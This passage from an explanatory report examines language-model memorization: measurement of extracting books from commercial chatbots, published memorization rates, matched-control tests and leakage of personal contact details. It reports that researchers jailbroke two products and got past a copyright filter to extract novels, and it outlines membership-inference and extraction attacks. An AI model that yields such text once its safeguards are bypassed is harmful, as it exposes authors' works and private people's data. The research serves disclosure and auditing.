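| Near copies with a combined probability of at least 0.1 percent | 2.57% |

The highest rate is more than four times the lowest for the same model and passages. On 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after OLMo 2 was trained, the rates stayed close to zero, so coincidental matches alone do not explain the higher rate under the looser definition.

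Exact matching also understates the effect of model size. Llama 2 7B had 240 extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby*, compared with 535 for the 13B model and 4,324 for the 70B model. Of these, 76 passages in the smallest model and 1,606 in the largest were extractable only as near copies. The largest model could not have produced 1,289 of those 1,606 passages exactly under the test's sampling settings. The near copies typically differed from the original in the spacing around a dash, a spelling or the punctuation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the book.

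For Wikipedia text, by contrast, larger versions of OLMo 2 put slightly more of their probability on the exact wording. A developer correcting for near copies would therefore have to measure the correction separately for each model and kind of text.

### Four commercial products

Results on open-weight models may not apply to chatbots, because companies train chatbots to refuse some requests and may filter their output. Outsiders also cannot inspect the probabilities that chatbots assign to text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four products between mid-August and mid-September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

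The researchers used 14 books. Eleven were under copyright in the United States, and two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, were in the public domain. They chose most of these 13 because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. The fourteenth book was a control, a novel published on July 31, 2025, too late for any of the products to have trained on it. In the main experiments, they supplied only a short opening from each book, and the products generated the rest.

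Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without one, although Gemini's copyright filter interrupted some early runs before the researchers found a way around it.

The main measure is the share of a book's words that a product reproduced nearly word for word and in the right order:

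near-verbatim recall = words in matching blocks / words in the book

A block had to contain at least 100 matching words, with only small gaps, to count. This rule excluded short phrases that a model could produce by chance. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Product | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest matching block | Fees for the main stage |
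|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

For comparison, the longest string that Nasr and colleagues had recovered from ChatGPT in 2023 was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 percent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and at least 32 percent of three other books. But most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. No product got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan, or of the control.

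Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, but the book is so long that this came to about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced none of the book by the same measure, yet it wrote scenes with the same characters and events in different words. The researchers did not count such text as extraction, though copyright law covers more than near-exact copying.

The 4 percent for GPT-4.1 reflects its refusals more than its memory. In the main experiment, it stopped at the end of the first chapter, but a more intensive procedure, which used more of the book's own text, recovered more. The amount of the same Harry Potter novel that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced also varied considerably across nine combinations of settings.

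#### The companies' responses and the limits of the study

Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. They report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. On November 29 they saw that Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, but they do not attribute the change to their findings. When the 90 days ended, their procedure still worked on some of the products.

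The researchers warn against using their results to rank the products. They adjusted the settings for each product to recover as much text as possible and mostly report the best run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most text, but this does not show that it had memorized more than the others. A fair comparison would need many more books and the same conditions for every product.

The results also do not describe what most users see, because the researchers set out to obtain copyrighted text, sometimes with a jailbreak and hundreds of requests for a single book. A complete copy from Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cost more than $100, and the researchers agree that there are easier ways to pirate a novel. But the effort they needed mainly shows how well the safeguards worked, not whether the models had memorized the text.

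These products date from 2025, so the study does not show how the models on sale at the end of 2026 behave. A newer model might reproduce less because it has memorized less or because its safeguards are better, and an outside test may not be able to tell which. Another 2026 study reported that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 90 percent of some books, but Cooper (2026) rejects its measurement method in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

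### The rates that developers publish

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that Gemini 2 models memorize long text at a much lower rate than earlier models. Ahmed and colleagues recovered three quarters of a novel from one of the Gemini 2 models. Both findings can be correct, because Google's rate is an average over the training data and a single novel hardly affects it.

Several developers now publish such rates, but they do not all count the same thing.

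| Model | Published result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 1.13% with 50-token sequences and 3.91% with 1,000-token sequences | Outputs that include the exact continuation of a training text, weighted by how common each kind of text is |
| Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion parameters | Much lower than for earlier Google models | Outputs that match the next 50 tokens of a training text exactly or with differences of up to 10 percent |
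| Gemini 2.5 | Much lower than for earlier Google models | Outputs that match training text, exactly or approximately |
| Apertus, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Similarity score of about 0.18, the same as for unrelated text | Resemblance between the output and the next 500 tokens of books planted in the training data |

Meta's figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One percentage is more than three times the other for the same model, so "a memorization rate of about one percent" means little without the length of the test sequences. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.6 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, because that figure is for a smaller model and covers only books.

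Google tested Gemma 3 the same way it later tested VaultGemma. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) plots the resulting rates on a logarithmic chart and gives no percentages in the text. Google also counted approximate matches, which were about 24 times as common as exact matches in Gemma 3, compared with 14 times in Gemini 1.5 and 1.5 times in Gemma. As exact copying declines, a test that counts only exact copies misses a growing share of the remaining copied text.

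The Gemma 3 results offer some support for developers' claims about scale. The versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had almost the same memorization rate, and only the 1-billion-parameter version had a lower rate. But Google also trained the larger versions on more data, from 4 trillion tokens for the 4-billion-parameter model to 14 trillion for the largest, which may have offset part of the effect of more parameters.

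Google's *VaultGemma* paper attributes the decline across generations of Gemma to changes in the models' architecture and training method. This explanation is more useful to a regulator than breadth, because a developer can say what it changed and measure the model before and after.

In a footnote, the Gemma 3 report denies implying that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. It says a model memorizes "attributes" of the data, from which it can sometimes generate the data itself. Google made a stronger version of this claim to the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023. Under either description, the test measured how often the model outputs near copies.

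#### How an audit can miss a memorized book

A large random sample can easily leave out a particular book. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains 1,000 separate passages of 100 tokens, while a training set of 14 trillion tokens contains 140 billion. Suppose an auditor tests a million passages chosen at random. If the training data include one copy of the novel, the sample has about a 0.7 percent chance of containing any passage from it. With 100 copies, the chance is about one half, and one passage would change the overall rate by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

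Google instead samples evenly from each source, but the same problem remains. An average rate can show that a new training method reduces memorization overall, but finding out whether a model has memorized a particular book, such as *1984*, requires testing the model on that book.

Apertus is a family of open models. Its developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free digital books, in the training data and varied how often each one appeared. They trained the models with Goldfish Loss, a method that leaves out some tokens when adjusting the weights so that the model does not learn a passage as one continuous sequence. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the output of both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model resembled the planted passages no more than it resembled unrelated books, however often the passages had appeared.

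So a large model can avoid memorizing repeated text if its developer trains it to. The evidence is stronger than an average rate of memorization because the developers knew exactly which texts to test and how often each one appeared in the training data. But the tests covered only planted passages. A famous novel enters a training set in many editions and fragments, so it would be useful to test one too.

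### Overall rates and ordinary use

Recovering a single book from a model is enough to disprove a company's claim that the model contains no copies, or that large models do not reproduce works. The amount recovered is a minimum, since longer prompts, looser matching or more attempts usually reveal more. A failed extraction proves much less, because a safeguard may have blocked the attempt.

Nobody can calculate an overall rate of memorization from these results. Ahmed and colleagues chose most of their books because another model had memorized them, and half of the 200 books in the earlier study were not chosen at random either. Results for single books, such as Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim*, don't show whether models memorize most novels or none. The 100 random books represent only Books3, not news articles, computer code or personal web pages.

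The extraction studies and the developers' rates both measure whether a model will continue known training text, not how often it reproduces such text in ordinary use. Most people ask chatbots for something else, so a16z may well be right that the overwhelming majority of outputs are not substantially similar to any particular work.

Even if a model reproduces training text in only a small share of conversations, it can produce many copies when it has many users. If a million users each happen to enter the opening of a memorized passage, and the model completes it word for word 0.1 percent of the time, about 1,000 of them will receive a copy. To learn how often chatbots reproduce training text in ordinary use, researchers would have to compare a sample of real conversations with the training data, and for commercial chatbots the companies hold both.

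## How far extraction results can be trusted

When a model outputs a passage from its training data, researchers usually infer that it had memorized the passage. This is a false positive if the model could have predicted the same words without having seen them, and critics who cite extraction results have to rule that out. Tests can also miss passages that the model has memorized, so developers who cite low extraction rates have to rule out false negatives.

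### Why researchers test 50 tokens

Extraction studies usually count a match only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. If a model gives each token of ordinary unseen text a probability of one quarter on average, it has about a one in a million chance of producing the next 10 tokens exactly, and about a 1 in 10^30 chance of producing the next 50. Ten tokens can also all be part of a stock phrase that any good model will complete, while stretches of 50 tokens are rarely so predictable.

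The convention does not exclude every false positive. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 50-token passages from a data set it had not been trained on, and it completed some of them. Few outsiders can run this check on a commercial model, because they would need a comparable model that had never seen the text. The alternative is to test the same commercial model on text it has not seen.

### Comparing training text with matched controls

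Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turned this alternative into a formal test in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, published in July 2026. The test uses matched controls, meaning text known not to be in the training data but otherwise like the text under test. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the opening of a training passage and compute the probability that it continues with the exact words that follow. This probability is the passage's score.
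2. Score a set of matched controls in the same way.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate and use the controls' scores to set a threshold that text the model has not memorized would exceed no more often than that.
4. Claim memorization only for passages that score above the threshold.

For a single passage and N controls, the test amounts to computing a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

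Suppose an auditor tests one newspaper article against 99 control articles that the same newspaper published after the model was trained. Three of the controls score at least as high as the tested article, so p = (1 + 3) / 100 = 0.04. If the model had not memorized the tested article, and that article were otherwise like the controls, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100 and would have a 4 percent chance of ranking in the top four. The auditor can therefore claim memorization at a false-positive rate of 5 percent but not at 1 percent. With 99 controls, p cannot fall below 0.01, so a standard stricter than 1 percent requires more controls.

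Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after the cutoff. Each prompt was 50 tokens long.

| Result | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages that the model completed exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
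| Share of apparent hits that prediction alone could explain | about 24% | about 5% |
| Training passages memorized, using probabilities and a false-positive rate of about 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

A researcher who tested only training text would have reported a rate of 7.54 percent for 10-token passages. About 24 percent of those hits would have been false, and the comparison doesn't show which ones. At 50 tokens the model completed only one control passage, which turned out to have been in the training data, so even the 5 percent is an overestimate.

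The model completed ten times as many short passages as long ones, but the long ones provide more evidence of memorization. Under a strict limit on false positives, a 10-token continuation counted as memorized only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.95. For a 50-token continuation, the threshold was about 0.000009.

### Very low thresholds for books

A book's author wants results for that book rather than for a sample of Wikipedia, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired four books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors, published too late for Meta to have used them. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage in both books of each pair, then used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

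They first had to remove older text that the newer books quote. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes "The Raven," which the model had certainly seen. Leaving those lines in would have raised the threshold and hidden real memorization.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21, or an average probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 per token. Apart from the quotations, no passage in the newer books scored above these thresholds. A passage whose tokens each have a probability of one half scores about 10^-15, far above anything in these controls.

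| Book | Share above its threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | almost none | almost none |

By this standard, the earlier study of 200 books was very cautious, since it counted only passages with a probability of at least 0.1 percent.

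The book thresholds, however, are less rigorous than the Wikipedia test, because each is the highest score in one control book, with no calculated false-positive rate. If an author's new book were harder to predict than the old one, perhaps because it introduced new characters, the threshold would be too low and the result too high. But as the last column of the table shows, raising the thresholds 100,000-fold removes less than a fifth of the coverage of any of the three memorized books, so their results don't depend on an exact threshold.

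At these low thresholds, a passage can also count as memorized even if no user could realistically extract it. A user needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a passage with probability p at least once. For a passage at 10^-21, that is 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and that a user could also obtain with a realistic number of attempts. The model has memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a user making 100,000 attempts per passage could extract only 12.3 percent of it exactly, or 18.7 percent with small differences.

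### Why a failed test is not evidence of absence

*Killer Instinct* was in Llama 3.1's training data, yet the test found almost no sign of it. A score below the threshold therefore doesn't show that a book was absent from training. It also doesn't show that the model memorized none of the book, only that text the model never saw can score as high.

The amount of memorization measured may also depend on the prompt. A developer who tested Llama 3.1 70B on *Beloved* with only short prompts would report, in good faith, far less memorization than longer prompts reveal.

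Exact matching also causes false negatives. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, by Ippolito, Tramer and colleagues, argued that defining memorization as exact copying is too restrictive, and pointed out that some companies' safeguards had the same weakness. If one word of a memorized passage is changed, a filter that blocks only exact copies lets it through, and a test that counts only exact copies does not record the failure.

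A stricter threshold produces fewer false claims that a model has memorized text, but it also misses more memorized text. Researchers in this field generally consider a false claim the worse error. That is sensible when the goal is to prove memorization, but it is a poor rule for an authority that has to decide whether to believe a developer who denies it.

### A disputed claim about whole books

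*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher extraction figures than most earlier studies of commercial models. According to the paper, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90 percent of some copyrighted books from prompts that described the plot but included none of the books' text.

The researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one in about half as many words, keeping the order of events. They fine-tuned the models to turn such summaries back into the original excerpts. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from other books and collected 100 outputs for each summary.

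The researchers tested 81 books by 47 authors. For 30 books, they fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the other 51, they used only novels by Haruki Murakami, so the fine-tuning data could not have supplied the text of, say, Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

Their main measure was the share of each book that the outputs covered:

coverage = words of the book in at least one match of five or more words / words in the book

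A match could come from any of the outputs and anywhere in the book, but the researchers removed runs of five or more words that also appeared in the summary. Average coverage was 48.5 percent for the models fine-tuned on Murakami and 35.2 percent for those fine-tuned on the book's own author. GPT-4o averaged 7.4 percent before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on real books reactivates text the models had memorized during their original training.

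Cooper, who led the study of 200 books, published a critique in September 2026, after people involved in actual or possible copyright lawsuits had asked about using the paper as evidence. Cooper questions whether this measure shows that models memorize books, but does not doubt that they do.

#### Five-word matches

Five words in a row can easily match by coincidence, and the coverage measure adds up such matches from many thousands of outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage of Sally Rooney's *Conversations with Friends*, for example, was 40.5 percent, but the longest match the paper reports from any single output is 19 words.

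Cooper objected that the paper did not report how long the matches were. The current version includes a breakdown of match lengths, although it does not cite Cooper's note. The averages in the last column below are calculated from that breakdown.

| Books and models | Covered by matches of 5 or more words | Covered by matches of more than about 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
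| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Average after fine-tuning on Murakami | 48.5% | about 2.7% |
| Average after fine-tuning on the same author | 35.2% | about 0.6% |

Fifty words is a stricter standard than the usual 50 tokens. Counting every match of at least 20 words, a more lenient standard than usual, raises the Murakami average only to about 5.7 percent. The breakdown supports Cooper's objection for the typical book, but it also shows that GPT-4o reproduced more than two thirds of *Coraline* in long passages, which coincidence cannot explain.

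#### Words supplied by the prompt

A summary gives the model the names and events in order. Cooper illustrates the problem this creates with an invented scene from *The Lord of the Rings*. The summary says that Frodo, with his companion Sam, decided late one night to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh," and the book happens to contain the same eight words. The researchers' software would count this as memorization because no five consecutive words of the match appear in the summary. Cooper adds that GPT-4o's instructions were to use every sentence of the summary in order.

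Liu and colleagues tested whether summaries that revealed more of an excerpt led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they found almost no correlation. This is good evidence that the summaries do not explain the long matches. But the analysis used only the longest match for each excerpt, while Cooper is mainly concerned about the short matches, which make up most of the coverage.

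The same problem weakens another of the paper's findings, that the three models cover nearly the same parts of each book. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. But all three models also received summaries of the same excerpts, which could have led them to some of the same short phrases.

#### Missing controls

Cooper's main recommendation was to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Any coverage of those books would be a false positive.

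The current version of the paper has a weaker control. The researchers compared each of 30 books with outputs that the models wrote for unrelated books and found average coverage of 11.1 percent, almost a third of the 35.2 percent average for the same books. The true share of false positives may be higher, because a summary of an unrelated book does not supply the right names and events.

The control experiment, which fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories, raises a similar doubt. The model's coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3 to 19.4 percent, while its longest match in a single output stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues call this result "near-zero extraction." Cooper replies that 19.4 percent cannot be treated as almost nothing in a control if it is treated as a fifth of a book elsewhere.

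#### Cost and the matches that remain

Cooper also criticized the paper for not reporting its costs, and estimated them at $11,500 or more for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 per book. For that money, a buyer would get scattered fragments mixed with other text, and would need the book itself to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. These are strong objections to the paper's suggestion that such outputs could replace sales of the books, but they have no bearing on whether the models memorized the books.

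Cooper accepts that a model could not produce a 200-word match by rearranging a summary, and the longest match in the paper is more than 460 words. The long matches are real extraction. Many came from models fine-tuned only on Murakami, so those models must have learned the text in their original training. The paper shows that fine-tuning can make a model output long passages that a chatbot normally would not, but it does not show that the models had memorized 85 or 90 percent of any book.

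### Can a model reproduce text it never saw?

Some researchers argue that reproducing a text is poor evidence of memorization because models also complete passages they never trained on. Morris and colleagues' experiments on web text give this some support. With enough training data, their models were no better at completing passages they had trained on than passages they hadn't.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues answer that text may seem absent from a model's training data when the data contain a near copy. Liu and colleagues show how easily this can happen. They searched two collections of web pages, with more than 8 trillion tokens in total, for the 50 longest passages they had extracted from each book. On average, an exact search failed to find 61 percent of the passages, and a search that ignored capitalization and punctuation failed to find 26 percent. The exact search missed a passage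 from *The Hunger Games* because one copy had straight quotation marks and the other had curly ones. Both searches missed a passage from *Divergent* that was in one of the collections, because a website had inserted other text in the middle.

Llama 3.1 70B gives many passages of the first Harry Potter novel a probability of at least one half, so it would generate each of them in two attempts or fewer on average. The highest probability for any passage in the four control books, excluding quotations, was about 10^-21. Luck and general skill at predicting English cannot account for a difference of more than 20 orders of magnitude. A cruder version of the argument compares the model to a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually type any text, but this ignores how few attempts the model needs.

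The skeptics are right about short passages, as the 10-token results show. They are also right that a reproduced passage does not show which copy the model learned it from. A model could have learned a famous page from reviews, fan sites or pirated excerpts without training on the book itself. Liu and colleagues found 80 of their 81 books in two pirated collections, while about 13 percent of the extracted passages longer than 150 words were in neither web collection, even under the looser search. They call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete books. It is not conclusive, because the two web collections do not cover the whole web and the looser search could still miss a copy.

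## Leakage of personal data

Famous novels are long and often appear in training data many times, while a private person's phone number takes up a few tokens and may appear only once. The dilution claim should therefore be strongest for personal data, and the evidence on broad models largely supports it. Attackers can seldom tell whether a particular document was in a large language model's training data. But such models do output some people's contact details, and much of the protection disappears when a company trains a broad model further on a small set of records.

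### How to score a membership inference attack

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A developer trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an item from the training data or a new item of the same kind. The attacker can query the model and has to say whether the item was in the training data.

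The simple attack that NIST describes relies on a low loss, but some items are easy for any model to predict, so a low loss may mean nothing. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, corrects for this:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on data like the target model's, some with the item and some without it.
2. The attacker measures each reference model's loss on the item, which gives one distribution of losses for models that trained on it and another for models that did not.
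3. The attacker measures the target model's loss on the item and computes a ratio:

Λ = P(this loss, if the model trained on the item) / P(this loss, if it did not)

4. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the item was in the training data.

Lowering the threshold correctly flags more training items, raising the true-positive rate, but also wrongly flags more items from outside the training data, raising the false-positive rate. Researchers often summarize performance across all possible thresholds in a single score, the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Wei and colleagues used the AUC for the Hubble models.

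Averages of this kind can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1 percent of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05 percent of the time for every user. Both average 50.05 percent accuracy, but Attack A exposes some people with certainty, while Attack B is practically useless.

The same pattern appeared with a real image classifier. The simple loss attack was right about 60 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time on the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, which it ranks as most likely to be in the training data. The attack was good at recognizing images that were not in the data, which does not harm anyone.

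False positives matter most when few of the people an attacker tests are in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients with a rare disease, and an attacker tests a million local residents, including all the patients.

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Patients flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
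| First attack | 50% | 1% | 500 | 9,990 | about 5% |
| Second attack | 5% | 0.001% | 50 | about 10 | about 83% |

The second attack finds a tenth as many patients, but anyone it flags probably has the disease. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many training items an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent or less.

### Near-chance results on broad models

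*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. On the versions trained on deduplicated data, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 for any kind of text except computer code. The best attack on the largest model (12 billion parameters) scored 0.558 on the Pile as a whole.

Part of the explanation directly supports the developers' claim. Large language models usually make about one pass over an enormous training data set. When Duan and colleagues tested models that had made more passes, the attacks worked better. They also tested Pythia models at successive points in a single pass. After an early peak, the attacks generally became less successful as the models trained on more data.

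The other part of the explanation is less reassuring because it concerns the test, not the model. Texts outside the training data often share wording with texts inside it. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles that Duan and colleagues used as non-members also appeared somewhere in the training data. The attacks also confidently classified a training text as new after the researchers changed a few of its tokens. A model could have memorized the piano tuner's number from one version of her page, and an attack that used a slightly different version could still classify the page as absent from the data.

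Some earlier studies reported much higher success, but Duan and colleagues attribute this mainly to those studies comparing training texts with newer texts that the model had not been trained on. An attack can do well on such a comparison by detecting how old a text is.

An attacker who has many documents from the same source is more likely to succeed. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) combined weak evidence from individual paragraphs and found that attacks on language models can work when they test multiple documents together. Broad training data may therefore protect someone with one web page better than someone who has written a blog for twenty years.

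### A stronger attack

The attacks on Pythia used little compute, so they might have failed because they were too weak rather than because the models leak little about their training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* by running the LiRA attack at a much larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web pages from C4. Most of their attacks used 128 reference models.

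| Parameters | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | One pass over the recommended amount of data | 0.699 |
| 302 million | One pass over the recommended amount of data | 0.689 |
| 1,018 million | One pass over the recommended amount of data | 0.553 |
| 44 million | One pass over the recommended amount of data | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Two passes over half as much data | 0.744 |
| 140 million | First of ten passes | 0.573 |
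| 140 million | All ten passes | 0.797 |

The LiRA attack did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. The amount of training data followed the Chinchilla rule, so larger models also had more data, and the results showed no steady trend with size. When Hayes and colleagues instead gave every model about 8.3 million texts, the attack found more training items as the models grew. This matches the controlled experiments on memorization, in which extra parameters increased the risk and extra data reduced it. However, for a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC did not fall steadily as data increased. It peaked at about a million texts and was lower for much smaller and much larger sets.

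An AUC below 0.7 averages over texts that differ greatly in how exposed they are. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training items, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Texts used late in training tended to be more exposed, although text length complicated this pattern.

Chance also affects which texts an attack identifies. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so texts, varying only the random seed that determined their order. The attack's AUC was about 0.75 every time. But at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, its decisions on 18.4 percent of the training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the 127 copies. Correctly flagging one of these texts is a matter of luck, which is good news for developers. However, the instability also means that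 an auditor can learn little about any one person from a steady average.

Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what cheaper attacks could achieve. Few attackers could afford to train even one model like a commercial chatbot, let alone 128. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found LiRA significantly less effective and less reproducible under realistic conditions than earlier work had suggested. It reports a strong relationship between the attack's success and the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that overfitting is the main concern, at least for average risk.

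Even a successful membership inference attack may do no harm. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that membership threatens privacy only if it reveals something new about a person. Being in a national census, for example, reveals nothing new because the census covers the entire population. This suggests a better argument from breadth than the dilution claim, because being in a copy of the public web reveals almost nothing about anyone. The argument fails for narrow, sensitive data such as an addiction clinic's records.

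### Why extraction can succeed where membership inference fails

Suppose a model has memorized the phone numbers of one person in a thousand and nothing about the others. A membership inference study of a random sample would have an expected AUC of 0.5005, which is practically indistinguishable from guessing, even though an attacker with the right prompts could extract every memorized number.

Copies of the same information are a second reason. If 500 online directories list the piano tuner's number, a model may recite it whether or not her own page was in the training data. A membership test on her page would find nothing, because training on one more copy barely changes the model.

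A text can also be easy to identify as training data but hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that the membership inference attack LiRA had ranked highest and computed the probability that the model would continue each one correctly for 50 tokens. The highest probability was about 0.0067, or one in 150, and most were below 10^-43. They found no correlation between a text's vulnerability to membership inference and its vulnerability to extraction. A developer who reports that membership inference failed has therefore not shown that extraction would fail.

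### Contact details in model output

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates from a search of the Pile that it contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and 300,000 US and Canadian phone numbers. The researchers checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine items. They then gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and counted how often the model's most probable continuation reproduced the item exactly.

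| Kind of item | Number tested | Reproduced by the model with 160 million parameters | Reproduced by the model with 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers | 142 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| All items | 483 | 2.7% | 13.6% |

Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses. Phone numbers showed no clear trend across the six model sizes, and the largest model reproduced six of the 142. That is encouraging for people whose phone numbers are in the training data, although the sample is small. The researchers sampled equally from five kinds of source, such as academic and conversational text, so the 13.6 percent figure is not an estimate for all the contact details in the Pile.

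They also had no matched controls, and contact details are unusually easy to guess. If a page mentions Maria Lopez of Lopez Pianos, a model that was not trained on the page might well produce maria@lopezpianos.com.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured the effect of such clues. For each email address or phone number, they calculated how much of it the prompt already contained. In its basic form, the measure is

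overlap = length of the longest string that the item and the prompt share / length of the item

If the prompt gives the tuner's fax number, which differs from her phone number only in the last of ten digits, the overlap is 0.9.

The researchers tested three multilingual models on personal data in 32 languages, all from the models' own training data. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model (13 billion parameters) recovered 1.08 percent of email addresses and 0.23 percent of phone numbers. In nearly all of these cases, the prompt overlapped heavily with the target, and many of the phone numbers followed a fax number or a neighboring extension. When the researchers counted only prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to almost zero in every language. Giving the model a person's name and asking for an email address worked at most 0.06 percent of the time.

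These results are the most favorable to developers on personal data, and they show that a raw extraction rate can greatly overstate memorization. Clues in the prompts cannot account for all of the Pythia results, because recovery was already far lower in the multilingual models than in Pythia before any correction for clues. The models and their training data also differ. Excluding prompts with clues also excludes some items that a model may have memorized, since a page that names a business usually gives its address as well.

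A test without such clues found more. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted GPT-J 5,000 times with an empty email header containing only the words "From," "To" and "Subject." Over three runs, the output included an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in the emails of the energy company Enron, which were part of the model's training data. Some matches may be chance combinations of a common name and the company's usual address format. Many of the addresses probably also recur throughout the collection, so the result is stronger evidence of leakage for frequent correspondents than for people who appear only once.

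These rates do not apply to more sensitive facts. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) tested email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, and it warns against applying its estimates to financial or health information without a separate evaluation.

### When a company adapts a broad model to narrow data

The experiments on forgetting suggest that when a bank or hospital fine-tunes a language model on its own records, the earlier broad training does little to reduce the risk that the model will leak them. The organization may also train the model on its small data set several times.

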